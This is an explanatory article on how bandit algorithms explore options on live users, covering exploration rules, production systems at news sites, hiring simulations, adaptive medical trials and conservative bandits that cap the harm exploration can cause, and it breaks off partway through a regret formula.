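# Bandit exploration in deployed AI systems, its risks to users and the ways to limit it

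## How a bandit algorithm tries options on live users

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among several options when nobody knows in advance which is best and the only way to find out is to try them. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines with different, unlisted payout rates has to work out which to play while paying for every pull. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) traces the idea to a 1933 article by W. R. Thompson, who had clinical trials in mind, where each choice is a treatment for a patient. Companies now use bandit algorithms to choose news stories, advertisements, prices and search results, and researchers have begun to apply them to the prompts and models behind chatbots.

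In all of these uses, the system learns by trying options on live users. Some users receive an option that the system expects to be worse, or knows little about, so that later users can receive a better one. Some people consider this ordinary product improvement. Others want the algorithm to limit it, systems to learn from stored records first, or people to approve the options beforehand. Following one small system closely helps show what they disagree about.

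### One headline out of ten

Suppose a news site has ten headlines for the one spot at the top of its front page. For each visitor, the software picks a headline, and the visitor either clicks on it or doesn't. Each headline is an option (technical papers also say "arm" or "action"). The context is the information available before the pick, such as the visitor's location and device and the hour. The reward is the measured number that the system tries to increase, here 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A policy is a rule that maps each context to an option, or to a probability for each option. A simple policy might be "sports for phones in the evening, politics otherwise". A contextual bandit is an algorithm that receives a context, picks one option and then observes the result of that option only. Most sites also have a baseline policy, the trusted one already in use, which may just be the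 order the editors chose.

A bandit algorithm exploits when it chooses the option that looks best on the evidence so far, and explores when it chooses a different option to learn about it.

Exploration is necessary because feedback is partial. When a visitor sees headline 4 and leaves, the site records a response to that headline but cannot tell whether the visitor would have clicked on any of the other nine. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with supervised learning, where a model guesses whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat and the true label then shows whether each possible guess was right. Some choice problems provide more feedback than the headlines do. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a shop that tries out prices. A customer who buys at one price would presumably have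 bought at any lower one, so each sale gives information about several options. An investor who buys one stock can look up the day's change in all the others.

A system that only exploits can get stuck on an inferior option, however many visitors it serves. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The algorithm starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. If it happens to try the worst option first and gets two successes, that option looks best, so the algorithm picks it again. The estimate for that option settles towards 0.7, which is still above the 0.5 estimated for the other two. The algorithm therefore never tries either of them, including the one with the 0.9 success rate.

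Regret is the standard measure of what all this costs: the reward lost, in total, by not always having chosen the best option. Over $T$ visits, with $\mu^*$ for the average reward of the best option and $\mu(a_t)$ for the average reward of the option shown at visit $t$,

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

If the best headline draws clicks from 5% of visitors and the site shows one that draws 3%, that visit adds 0.02 clicks to the regret. When contexts matter, regret is measured against the best option for each visitor's context, since a headline that is excellent for one group can be useless for another. Regret is summed over visits and does not record who the visitors were.

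### Three rules for exploring

Every exploration rule must determine how often to show something other than the best-looking option, and which alternative to show. The three rules most common in textbooks send quite different users to the uncertain option. A second example from Russo and colleagues, with three headlines, illustrates the difference. Visitors have seen the first headline 1,000 times and clicked it 600 times, seen the second 1,000 times and clicked it 400 times, and seen the third only five times and clicked it twice. (Real click rates are far lower.) The first looks best, the second is almost certainly worse, and the third could be better or worse than either.

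#### Epsilon-greedy

The simplest rule tosses a weighted coin at each visit. Write $\hat\mu_t(a)$ for the average reward of option $a$ so far and $K$ for the number of options. Then

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \arg\max_a \hat\mu_t(a) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\ \text{any of the } K \text{ options, with equal chances} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon. \end{cases}$$

If the site with ten headlines sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 and receives a million visits, the algorithm shows the current best headline on 800,000 of them and picks a headline at random on the other 200,000. The random picks include the current best a tenth of the time, or on 20,000 visits, so 180,000 visits get a different headline. The propensity of the option shown is the probability with which the system chose it, which here is 0.82 for the current best headline and 0.02 for each of the others. If the current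 best really is best, with a click rate of 5%, and the other nine average 4%, exploring loses 1,800 clicks.

However, a person's chance of seeing an exploratory headline grows with repeated visits. If the site makes a new random choice each time about whether to explore, someone who comes back ten times has an 86% chance of seeing at least one.

In the three-headline example, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, about 7% of visitors get the uncertain third headline at random, and another 7% get the second, which has almost no chance of turning out best. Russo and colleagues object that the rule never stops trying poor options, and that this waste grows with their number. *Online Learning* (2018) adds that a constant $\varepsilon$ makes regret grow linearly, because the millionth visitor is as likely to be randomised as the first. The usual remedy is to shrink $\varepsilon$ as evidence comes in, but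 that suits stable conditions better than a changing setting like news.

#### Upper confidence bounds

The second rule, usually shortened to UCB, involves no coin. It gives each option a bonus for being little known and shows the option with the highest total. In the original version, which Slivkins sets out, with $n_t(a)$ for the number of times option $a$ has been shown,

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[ \hat\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_t(a)}} \right].$$

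An option can have the highest score because its average is high or because its bonus is large, and the bonus falls each time somebody sees the option. After the 2,005 visits in the example, the first headline scores about 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72, the second 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52, and the third 0.40 + 1.74 = 2.14. The next visitor is therefore certain to get the third headline, and so is the one after. If its average stays at 0.4, roughly 140 visitors in a row receive it before its score drops below the first headline's and the algorithm returns to the first. Nobody receives the second headline in that stretch. Those roughly 140 visitors get a worse headline only because of when they arrived.

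UCB's exploration bonus is often larger than it needs to be, so practitioners shrink it. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) compares language models with bandit algorithms, and it uses a smaller constant in UCB's bonus because earlier work had found that this performs better in practice. With a smaller bonus, fewer users get a worse option while the algorithm explores, but the algorithm may drop a good option too soon.

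#### Thompson sampling

Thompson's own rule, from the 1933 article, keeps a whole range of plausible success rates for each option. For clicks the convenient form is the beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters. Each option starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely. A click adds one to the first parameter and a visit without a click adds one to the second. For each visitor the algorithm then draws one rate per option and shows the winner:

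$$\tilde\theta_a \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_a, \beta_a), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a \tilde\theta_a.$$

The third headline, with two clicks in five showings, has a wide distribution, Beta(3, 4). The first has a narrow one, Beta(601, 401), centered near 0.6. Russo and colleagues give the chances of being shown as about 0.82 for the first headline, practically zero for the second and 0.18 for the third. These are also the probabilities, given the evidence, that each headline is the best one, so the algorithm explores headlines that could plausibly be the best. The chances adjust quickly. One more click on the third headline raises its chance to about 0.29, and one more showing without a click lowers it to about 0.10.

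Epsilon-greedy shows the third headline to about seven of the next hundred visitors, while UCB shows it to all hundred. Thompson sampling would start at around eighteen in a hundred and adjust after each result. In the long run, UCB and Thompson sampling, which both use uncertainty, have much better guarantees. *Can large language models explore in-context?* gives their regret as growing with $\sqrt{KT \log T}$, and that of a well-tuned epsilon-greedy with $T^{2/3}$. When traffic grows a thousandfold, $T^{2/3}$ grows a hundredfold and $\sqrt{T}$ about thirtyfold.

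Real traffic shows a similar gap. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes how Yahoo could run a bandit on its front page. The algorithm explores on a small "learning bucket" of page views, while a "deployment bucket" always gets the article with the best current estimate. Li and colleagues replayed about 36 million logged visits from a week in May 2009 through several algorithms. With all the data available for learning, epsilon-greedy drew 17% fewer clicks per view in the learning bucket than in the deployment bucket. For UCB the shortfall was under 2%. The two algorithms did equally well in the deployment bucket, so the choice between them mostly affected visitors in the learning bucket. The comparison left out Thompson sampling, and each algorithm's parameter was tuned beforehand, which a site can't always do when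 its content is new.

### The production loop

In a working product, the next visitor arrives before the reward from the previous one, although the textbook rules assume the opposite. This delay is the reason for most of the engineering. Agarwal and colleagues, who built a general bandit service at Microsoft, divide the work into a repeating cycle of four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy.

The servers that answer the user do the exploring, and they have to pick an option within about ten milliseconds. When they choose, they also record the context, the option, the propensity and a unique identifier. The click comes back later, often from the user's browser by a different route, and a separate component uses the identifier to match it to the record. Learning then runs on the completed records and produces a new policy. The servers then receive this policy, and the cycle repeats. Analysts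 can later use the logged propensities to estimate how a different policy would have performed, which is called off-policy evaluation.

If the system learned from clicks as they came in, it would overrate options that get clicks quickly, such as clickbait. Agarwal and colleagues therefore hold every record for the same fixed period and count the reward as zero if none has arrived by then. On the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news portal, the period was ten minutes, and the servers received a new model every five minutes. The site used epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon$ at 33%, compared with 20% in the worked example. Agarwal and colleagues explain these settings by the volume of data and how fast news changes.

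Delayed model updates also change which users are exposed to exploration. With MSN's settings, up to fifteen minutes could pass between the first poor result from a badly misleading headline and a model that accounts for it. The site handled thousands of requests a second, and even at one thousand, the old policy would serve 900,000 requests in fifteen minutes. The effect is severe under plain UCB because the counts stay frozen until the next model arrives, so every visitor with the same context gets the same uncertain option. The two randomised rules instead keep showing it to a steady fraction of visitors.

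Mundane logging errors can corrupt what the system learns. For example, MSN's editors sometimes lock a story into the top position, overriding the algorithm's choice. If the log then pairs the editors' story with the propensity of the algorithm's story, the record is false, and the system learns from false data. Slivkins lists other errors, including background facts that change between the decision and the training, and rewards that are attached to the wrong decision. He also places a checkpoint before deployment, where the new policy can be compared with the old one, either by a person or by an estimate from the log. A safety gate is a check of this kind, which an option or a policy must pass before it reaches users or reaches more of them.

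### Four practices that look alike

Users can't easily tell a bandit from several other things that companies do, because in each case they get an unfamiliar version of a product without an explanation. These practices differ in what varies and in whether the results change anything while the experiment is still running.

| Practice | What varies between users | What happens while it runs |
|---|---|---|
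| Fixed A/B test | Two or more finished versions of a product | Each version keeps its share of users until someone ends the test |
| Bandit | Options from a list | The shares move towards options with higher reward |
| Holdback | Most users have a new feature; one group deliberately goes without | The group stays without it, so that the company can measure the effect |
| Online reinforcement learning on a language model | The model itself, and so its replies | Repeated updates from users' reactions change the model |

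A fixed A/B test also randomises users, and it often gives more of them a worse option than a bandit would. An equal ten-way test on a million visits would show something other than the best headline on 900,000 of them, and strong early results would not change the split. In return, the test gives a clean comparison, which is why companies usually run it on a slice of traffic and then switch everyone to the winner. The versions under test can also be policies. Before adopting its bandit, MSN compared it with the editors' ordering in an A/B test, with the bandit running in one arm.

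In a holdback, one group keeps the older product while everyone else gets the new feature. If the feature does harm, the held-back group avoids it, and comparing the two groups may give the best available evidence of that harm. A company that ships a new model to all its users at once, with no comparison group, is running none of the four. The release may still harm users, but not as a result of bandit exploration.

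People most easily confuse bandits with online reinforcement learning, because both learn from live reactions. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) collects many cases in which a bandit picks which prompt to use, which language model should answer or which tool to call. The model's parameters can stay the same, and the options form a list that a person could read. In online reinforcement learning, which Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, has used in its product, training changes the parameters and there is no list of options. One user's reaction to a reply can change what the model writes to another user about an unrelated subject.

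### When one reply counts as one choice

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece from tens of thousands, but a bandit algorithm can treat the finished reply as a single option. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar in a technical-support project, where each response was one bandit choice. The context was the dialogue so far, the options were pointers to possible solutions, and the reward was negative when the customer asked for a human.

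This works under three conditions. The system has to know the probability with which it chose the reply, which is easy for a list of twenty pointers and harder for free text. The reward has to belong to that reply and arrive within the waiting period. And the reply must have little effect on the situations that come next. Most conversations fail the third condition, because the model's last reply is part of the next context. Agarwal and colleagues assume that contexts arrive independently from a fixed distribution, so that what a site has already shown doesn't affect which visitors come next.

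Including the earlier dialogue in the context, as the support project did, helps the algorithm respond to what has happened, but a bandit still credits each reply only with that reply's own reward. If an agreeable wrong answer earns a thumbs-up and then misleads the user for ten turns, the bandit records a success followed by unrelated difficulties. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish bandits, which rely on immediate feedback, from full reinforcement learning, which also models how one choice leads to the next situation. Full reinforcement learning is a much larger problem. With three reply styles, a bandit compares three options, while over ten turns there are 59,049 possible sequences of styles.

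A bandit algorithm is a reasonable way to choose code suggestions, which a programmer accepts or dismisses within seconds, at least when acceptance is the only outcome anyone wants to measure. It is poorly suited to a companion chatbot that talks to the same person every evening for a month.

### What may be tried, on whom, and who decides

All three exploration rules choose from a list of options and cannot check whether those options are acceptable. If one of the ten headlines is false, epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 will show it to about 20,000 visitors in a million even when it is never the current best, and to far more if it draws clicks. Whoever supplies the list therefore decides what the algorithm may try before it runs. At Yahoo, human editors curated the pool of articles, which changed every hour. At MSN, editors selected and ranked the stories before the bandit used them.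 An authorised option set is a list that a responsible person has approved for the system to try. Free-text replies from a language model have no such set unless somebody builds one.

Choosing which users to try an option on is a separate decision, and it depends mostly on the algorithm's settings: the size of $\varepsilon$ or of the UCB bonus, the share of traffic in the learning bucket, and the groups excluded from exploration. An exploration budget limits either the loss that exploration may cause or the share of users it may reach.

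Somebody has to choose the list of options and the ceiling on exploration. In the news systems, editors controlled the stories, engineers controlled the exploration rate, and readers had no part in either. The two choices are independent. A site may have an editor approve every headline and still randomise a third of its visits, as MSN did, or it may explore on only one visit in a hundred but with options that no person has read.

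## The case for exploring as ordinary product improvement

Companies constantly change their products without asking permission or giving notice, as when a news site moves a box or swaps in a new ranking model. People who see exploration as ordinary product improvement put bandits in the same category. They argue that a team that may choose the front page may also let an algorithm try stories on readers, provided the team could have shown any of those stories to everybody. They also argue that a system without exploration gets stuck on its past choices, and that a company that skips the experiment still exposes its users to an untested change.

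### How a system confirms its own choices

Suppose a site's editors have always put politics at the top for older readers. The site's records then contain almost nothing about how older readers respond to sports, so a model trained on them puts politics at the top again, and next month's records have the same gap. Agarwal and colleagues list this first among the failures that led them to build the Decision Service, Microsoft's bandit service. The older systems on the news sites they worked with didn't explore, so there was no way to evaluate the articles those systems didn't choose.

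Readers' interests also change quickly. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN traffic and tested it, without updates, on the next two days. It got 73% as many clicks on the second day, and 46% as many on the third, as a policy trained on that same day's data. Frequent retraining would recover some of that loss even without exploration, but a system has no data on how readers respond to a new article until it has shown the article to some of them.

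The best-known results on this side of the argument come from the Decision Service, though they are now old. MSN ran an A/B test of the service's bandit against its editors' ordering, which had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. The click-through rate (the share of views that end in a click) rose by more than 25% over two weeks on one segment of the page, and by 5.3% on another segment with ten times the traffic. Sessions per user and average session length held steady or improved, which Agarwal and colleagues took as a sign that clicks were a fair stand-in for longer-term goals. In early 2016 MSN made the bandit the default for all logged-in users. Complex, a much smaller site, saw a gain of over 30% against its editors' choices.

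Microsoft reported these figures for its own product. They also reflect several changes at once, because the new system explored, personalised the page and updated itself every few minutes. None of the tests compared it with the same system without exploration. A third deployment, at the advertising company TrackRevenue, raised revenue by 18%. The older system there was already an epsilon-greedy bandit but ignored context, so the gain measures the value of using context.

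Figures from 2016 can't show how much bandits improve products in 2025 and 2026. The 2026 survey by Chen, Lv and Xie shows that researchers use bandits in work on language models, but this doesn't establish measured gains for a product's users. Companies hold most of the relevant evidence. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024), in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency*, point out that large platforms run hundreds of experiments a week and rarely publish the results. In at least one field, hiring, exploration had barely started. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, found no sign that commercial résumé-screening tools used bandits. As far as they could tell, most relied on supervised learning, which only exploits.

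### Exploring among job applicants

Hiring is a good test of the argument about self-confirming systems, because a firm never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Li, Raymond and Bergman used 88,666 applications made to a large American company from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone. The study is a retrospective simulation, so it did not affect who got an interview.

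Li, Raymond and Bergman trained a model on the applicants whom the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017, to predict who would be hired if interviewed. Two versions of the model then worked through the nearly 40,000 later applications in rounds of 100, choosing as many people as the recruiters had and retraining after each round. One version chose the applicants with the highest predictions. The other, a form of UCB, added an exploration bonus for being unlike the people in the training data. With $X$ for an applicant's characteristics, $\bar X$ for their average and $V$ for a matrix that records how much the characteristics vary in the data so far, the score was

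$$s(X) = \hat{E}[Y \mid X] + 1.96\sqrt{(X-\bar X)^{\top} V^{-1} (X-\bar X)}.$$

The first term is the predicted chance of being hired. The second is large for someone with an unusual degree or work history, and it shrinks as results from similar people come in.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
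| Model without exploration | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Model with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

Both models chose candidates whom the company was much more likely to hire than those the recruiters picked. The model without exploration cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the model with an exploration bonus more than doubled that share without being given a diversity target.

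The hiring rates for the models are estimates because many of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. Li, Raymond and Bergman inferred those applicants' chances of being hired from similar people who were interviewed, giving extra weight to the kinds of applicant that recruiters seldom picked. The estimates would be wrong if recruiters were also using information in the résumés that is missing from the data. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and strict recruiters' picks did no better than lenient recruiters' picks, which makes it less likely that recruiters were using such information.

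The model could also learn only from applicants the company had actually interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre majors and the company had interviewed five, it could learn only from those five. Neither version showed any visible learning over the 16 months. The evidence that exploration speeds up learning comes from a separate simulation, in which Li, Raymond and Bergman artificially raised the quality of Black applicants over the year and the exploring model detected the change much sooner. In other simulations a group's quality fell, and the same model sharply cut the number of minority applicants it chose once it had learned of the decline, so an exploration bonus does not guarantee lasting diversity.

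Exploring seems to have only a small downside for the company, the gap between 27% and 32%, and by the end of the period the two models' estimates were practically identical. The effect on applicants is less simple because the number of interviews was fixed. The share of Asian interviewees fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43% under the exploring model, partly because the model already had so much data on Asian applicants. When Li, Raymond and Bergman withheld race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Asian share rose to 63% and the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%. So even when exploration improves the average and gives a chance to people whom the old system ignored, other applicants may lose interviews as a result.

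### A release to everyone is an experiment too

The other argument is that a company that doesn't run an experiment usually releases the change to everybody. Jesse Singal, writing for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, says people who rely on A/B tests ask why it would be acceptable to impose a policy on the whole population but not on half of it.

Suppose a site has a million users, 1% of whom complain in a normal week, and an update raises that to 1.2%. If everyone gets the update, complaints rise from 10,000 to 12,000, and the company can't easily tell whether the update or a week of bad news is responsible. If a random 5% get it, about 600 of those 50,000 users complain, compared with the 500 the company would expect from the complaint rate among the other 950,000. That difference is more than four times the usual chance variation. The company learns more about the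 update's effect, and the update causes about 100 extra complaints instead of 2,000.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer goes further in a 2019 talk on experiments in health care. Organisations with captive audiences, such as hospitals, schools and businesses, can run randomised experiments, and she argues that they often have an ethical obligation to do so to find out what their policies do. Thorburn and colleagues argue that experiments on a social media platform itself, with real users and real content, give the most reliable answers about whether its recommendation system damages mental health or deepens political division, because these are questions about causes. A platform that never randomises can't produce this evidence, even if a regulator demands it.

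This is mainly an argument for A/B tests. It extends to bandits that randomise and record the probability of each choice, since their data also allow the options to be compared. It is weaker for plain UCB, which can show every visitor the same option for a stretch of time.

The argument also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the company was going to release the update to everyone, a trial on 5% protects the remaining 95%. If it was going to keep the old version, the trial exposes 50,000 people to a risk that nobody would have faced. Bandit trials often fall into the second case. Because headlines are so easy to try, a team that lists ten may include several it would never have shown to all its readers.

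### Fewer people on the worse version

The faster a bandit finds the better version, the more people it keeps away from the worse one, compared with a fixed A/B test. For example, a shop with 20,000 visitors might have two checkout pages, one that turns 10% of visitors into buyers and another that turns 8%, and not know which is which.

An equal split sends 10,000 people to the worse page, which loses $10{,}000 \times 0.02 = 200$ sales. Once an epsilon-greedy rule with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ has settled on the better page, it picks a page at random on a tenth of visits, and half of those visits still go to the better page. The worse page therefore gets 1,000 visitors, and the shop loses 20 sales.

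But the rule needs time to settle, and until then it may favour the wrong page. While it does, 95% of visitors get the worse version, against 50% in the equal split. If the wrong page leads for $x$ visits in total, the expected loss is

$$0.019x + 0.001(20{,}000 - x) = 20 + 0.018x.$$

If the bandit favors the worse page for 2,000 visits, the shop loses 56 sales. It would have to favor that page for half of all visits to lose as many sales as an equal split would.

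But a careful A/B tester wouldn't split all 20,000 visitors. The usual sample-size calculation, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, gives about 3,200 visitors per page. A shop that stops there and moves everyone to the winner loses about 64 sales, assuming it picks correctly. Epsilon-greedy loses fewer only if it favours the wrong page for fewer than about 2,400 visits. Its advantage is real, but much smaller than the gap between 200 and 20 lost sales.

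The bandit also gives the shop a less precise estimate of the difference between the pages. The margin of error on the two-point gap is about 0.8 points either way if the 20,000 visitors are split equally, but about 1.7 points if 19,000 see one page and 1,000 see the other. This may not matter to a shop that only wants to sell more, but it matters a lot to anyone who has to convince other people, as a trial in newborn babies showed.

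### From Thompson to the ECMO trial

Thompson's 1933 article rested on the idea that doctors could act on early results, however thin, while collecting more. *Does Personalized Allocation Make Our Experimental Designs More Fair?*, a preliminary draft by Picard (2023), connects adaptive trials with the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of research ethics. Under the report's principle of beneficence, researchers should increase possible benefits and reduce possible harms, and a rule that moves patients towards the better treatment does this during the trial. In Picard's account, a conventional randomised trial is also fair in its own way, because everyone has the same chance of treatment under a rule simple enough to explain to patients beforehand.

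In 1985 Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial that applied the adaptive idea to ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood of infants whose lungs are failing. The allocation rule, "randomised play-the-winner", is similar to a bandit algorithm. It works like an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. A ball is drawn at random to decide the next infant's treatment, then put back. If the infant survives, the urn gains a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, it gains one for the other.

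The first infant received ECMO and survived, so the odds of the next infant receiving it rose to two to one. The second infant had a one-in-three chance of receiving conventional treatment, received it and died, which raised the odds of ECMO to three to one. The remaining ten infants all received ECMO and survived.

Supporters could say that the rule had worked as intended, because only one baby received the treatment that appeared to be worse. Critics replied that the comparison therefore depended on that one baby. If ECMO had made no difference, a single death among twelve infants would still have fallen on the one without ECMO about one time in twelve, a rough figure that ignores the changing odds of being assigned to each treatment.

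Too few doctors accepted the Michigan trial's result, so researchers in Boston randomised infants again, under a rule that stopped the randomisation once four had died on either treatment. Four of the ten on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO. In a larger British trial, published in 1996, 30 of 93 infants died in the ECMO group and 54 of 92 in the conventional group. ECMO was better, but more infants had gone without it in these later trials. An adaptive rule can protect the people inside an experiment and still produce so little evidence that others are given the worse treatment when the experiment is repeated.

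Most product tests don't have this problem, because a shop only has to convince itself and can change the page back next week. The ethical argument for adaptive allocation is therefore easier to apply to checkout pages than to trials on newborns, but it is also weaker there because much less is at stake.

### Whether people object to experiments as such

If exploration is ordinary product improvement, the anger people feel when they learn of experiments needs explaining. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation that supports the defenders of experiments. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often approved of giving everyone untested policy A, or giving everyone untested policy B, but disapproved of a randomised test to find out which was better. In one scenario, a hospital director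 wants doctors to remember how to prevent deadly infections, and uses posters, badges, or an experiment with both. The effect persisted when people had no reason to prefer A to B. If that explanation is right, part of the anger at experiments is a kind of mistake. However, all of the studies used written descriptions of fixed A/B comparisons, and none involved a bandit.

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) attributes apparent aversion to experiments to a statistical mistake. Suppose a test gives people one of two desserts at random, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert alone draws objections from 30%, but the experiment draws them from 60%, even though nobody dislikes experiments. The experiment should therefore be compared with the option each person likes least.

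Participants in the 2019 studies had rated only one policy each, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings from different people, using new data from 99 participants to estimate how closely one person's two ratings would agree. The aversion to experiments disappeared in the seven of nine scenarios they re-analysed, where the experiments scored 3.48 on average and the less acceptable policies 3.44. They left out the hospital scenario and one about a doctor who randomises blood-pressure drugs because they thought the design of those scenarios was at fault. In the hospital scenario, the director withholds a possibly life-saving measure from some patients for no stated reason, but only in the experimental version.

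Meyer's group disputed that the re-analysis had corrected an error. In their 2019 response, *Reply to Mislavsky et al.: Sometimes people really are averse to experiments*, they also noted that the critics' own research dealt with low-stakes corporate experiments. Heck, Chabris and colleagues then ran five preregistered studies, published in 2020 as *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, in which the same people judged the policies and the experiment. This design answers the dessert objection, and as the title indicates, some people still objected to the experiment while approving of both policies.

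Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) found experiment aversion again when they repeated the original study directly, but six variations gave null or mixed results. They concluded that the aversion was neither general nor robust. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) objected that the variations had changed many things at once. For example, participants had to judge several hospitals on six questions each and may have stopped paying attention.

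The aversion to experiments probably exists in some medical scenarios but doesn't appear reliably outside them. The critics' finding is more relevant to headlines and checkout pages because their studies were about companies. They found that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. This supports the ordinary-improvement view less than Meyer's result does. When people object to a product experiment, it is most likely because one of the options was objectionable, and a company can't dismiss the complaint as a prejudice against randomising. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of the dating site OkCupid, whose experiment included lying to customers about how well they matched a potential date. That would have been just as objectionable if the site had done it to everyone.

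In a passage quoted in Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Meyer and colleagues also warned that policymakers who expect objections may give up on randomised evaluation or carry it out in secret. Companies face the same temptation, and a bandit is easier to hide than an A/B test because it has no obvious end when a result would be announced. It is hard to predict how users would react if they knew. Picard notes that researchers have barely studied whether people in an experiment would rather have an algorithm or a human rule decide what they get, and that the findings of broader research on trust in algorithms are mixed.

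## The case for limiting exploration inside the algorithm

The second view accepts trials on live users only if the algorithm guarantees a limit on how much they harm those users, whereas a company that treats exploration as ordinary product improvement may explore as much as it likes. Because the limit is part of the program, it applies to every choice, including the many that nobody at the company reviews.

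*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the idea with a fictional company, Zonlex, whose website earns money from clicks. The manager suspects that a bandit would find a better landing page, but standard bandits experiment "wildly" at first, and Zonlex can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. The limit was therefore first meant to protect a company's income, and it protects users only to the extent that the reward measures something that matters to them.

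The algorithms that followed are all bandits in the strict sense. The evidence for them consists of proofs and of tests on simulated or recorded data, so it shows what they guarantee under their assumptions but gives little indication of how they behave in a live product.

### How a conservative bandit decides

Write $\mu_0$ for the average reward of the baseline and $\alpha$ for the share of it that the company is willing to lose. After every visit $t$, the expected reward of everything shown so far must satisfy

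$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t.$$

Wu and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the budget, which must never become negative. Choosing the baseline adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget, and choosing an option whose average reward is below $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ reduces it.

The algorithm can't calculate the budget exactly, because it doesn't know the true averages of the new options. Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, uses the worst case that the evidence still allows. At each visit it takes four steps:

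1. It calculates a range of plausible average rewards for each option.
2. It proposes the option whose range has the highest upper end, as ordinary UCB does.
3. It works out what the budget would be if every option, including the proposed one, were only as good as the lower end of its range.
4. If that figure is zero or more, it shows the proposed option. Otherwise it shows the baseline.

With $\lambda_a(t)$ for the lower end of option $a$'s range and $J_t$ for the proposed option, the figure in the third step is

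$$\xi_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \lambda_{a_s}(t) + \lambda_{J_t}(t) - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t.$$

The algorithm uses the latest evidence to value the past choices in the sum. If an option that looked doubtful turns out well, the algorithm also raises the value of earlier trials of that option, which gives it more budget to explore.

The guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$, where the company chooses $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$, a company that runs 200 such systems should expect up to ten to break their limits.

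### Fifty thousand failures within the limit

Suppose the baseline succeeds for 10% of users and the company sets $\alpha$ at 0.05. A new option has no record, so its lowest plausible success rate is zero. Each baseline choice adds $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$ to the budget, and each choice of the new option subtracts $0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.095$. The algorithm therefore needs 19 baseline choices for each exploratory one.

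On these terms, the algorithm may give the new option to 50,000 out of a million users. If the option fails every time, the other 950,000 users still produce 95,000 successes, or 95% of the 100,000 that the baseline alone would have produced. The guarantee holds even though the option failed for all 50,000 people who received it.

An A/B test on 5% of traffic would expose the same number, but the bandit's allowance depends on the evidence, as these figures for the same example show.

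| Lowest plausible success rate of the new option | Baseline choices needed for each showing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19 |
| 5% | 9 |
| 7% | 5 |
| 9.5% or more | 0 |

The limit permits the full 50,000, but a single bad option wouldn't reach it. UCB stops proposing an option once the upper end of its range falls below the baseline's 10%. With the simplest range that Wu and colleagues give, and $\delta$ at 0.05, an option that always fails reaches that point after about 5,800 showings. Eight such options could use up the whole allowance, and a site that keeps adding new ones could keep using it up indefinitely.

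The same arithmetic is hard on good options. If a new option really succeeds for 12% of users, the lower end of its range stays at zero for roughly its first 3,900 showings. At one showing in twenty, that takes about 77,000 visits, during which the algorithm budgets for a better option as if it might always fail. (Ranges designed for yes-or-no results would be narrower and shorten both figures.)

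Wu and colleagues require the limit to hold after every visit. If it applied only to the final total, a site could show the failing option to its first 50,000 visitors and make up the loss later. The stricter rule spreads the trials out, but in practice it lowers the reward somewhat, because the algorithm can't explore much early on.

### The price in regret

The obvious way to respect the limit is to show only the baseline until the budget could cover a standard bandit's worst losses, then run the bandit. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. In the worst case, it multiplies the regret by roughly $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 200 in the example.

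Conservative UCB mixes saving and exploring, and pays an added term instead. Its regret is of the order

$$\sqrt{TKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

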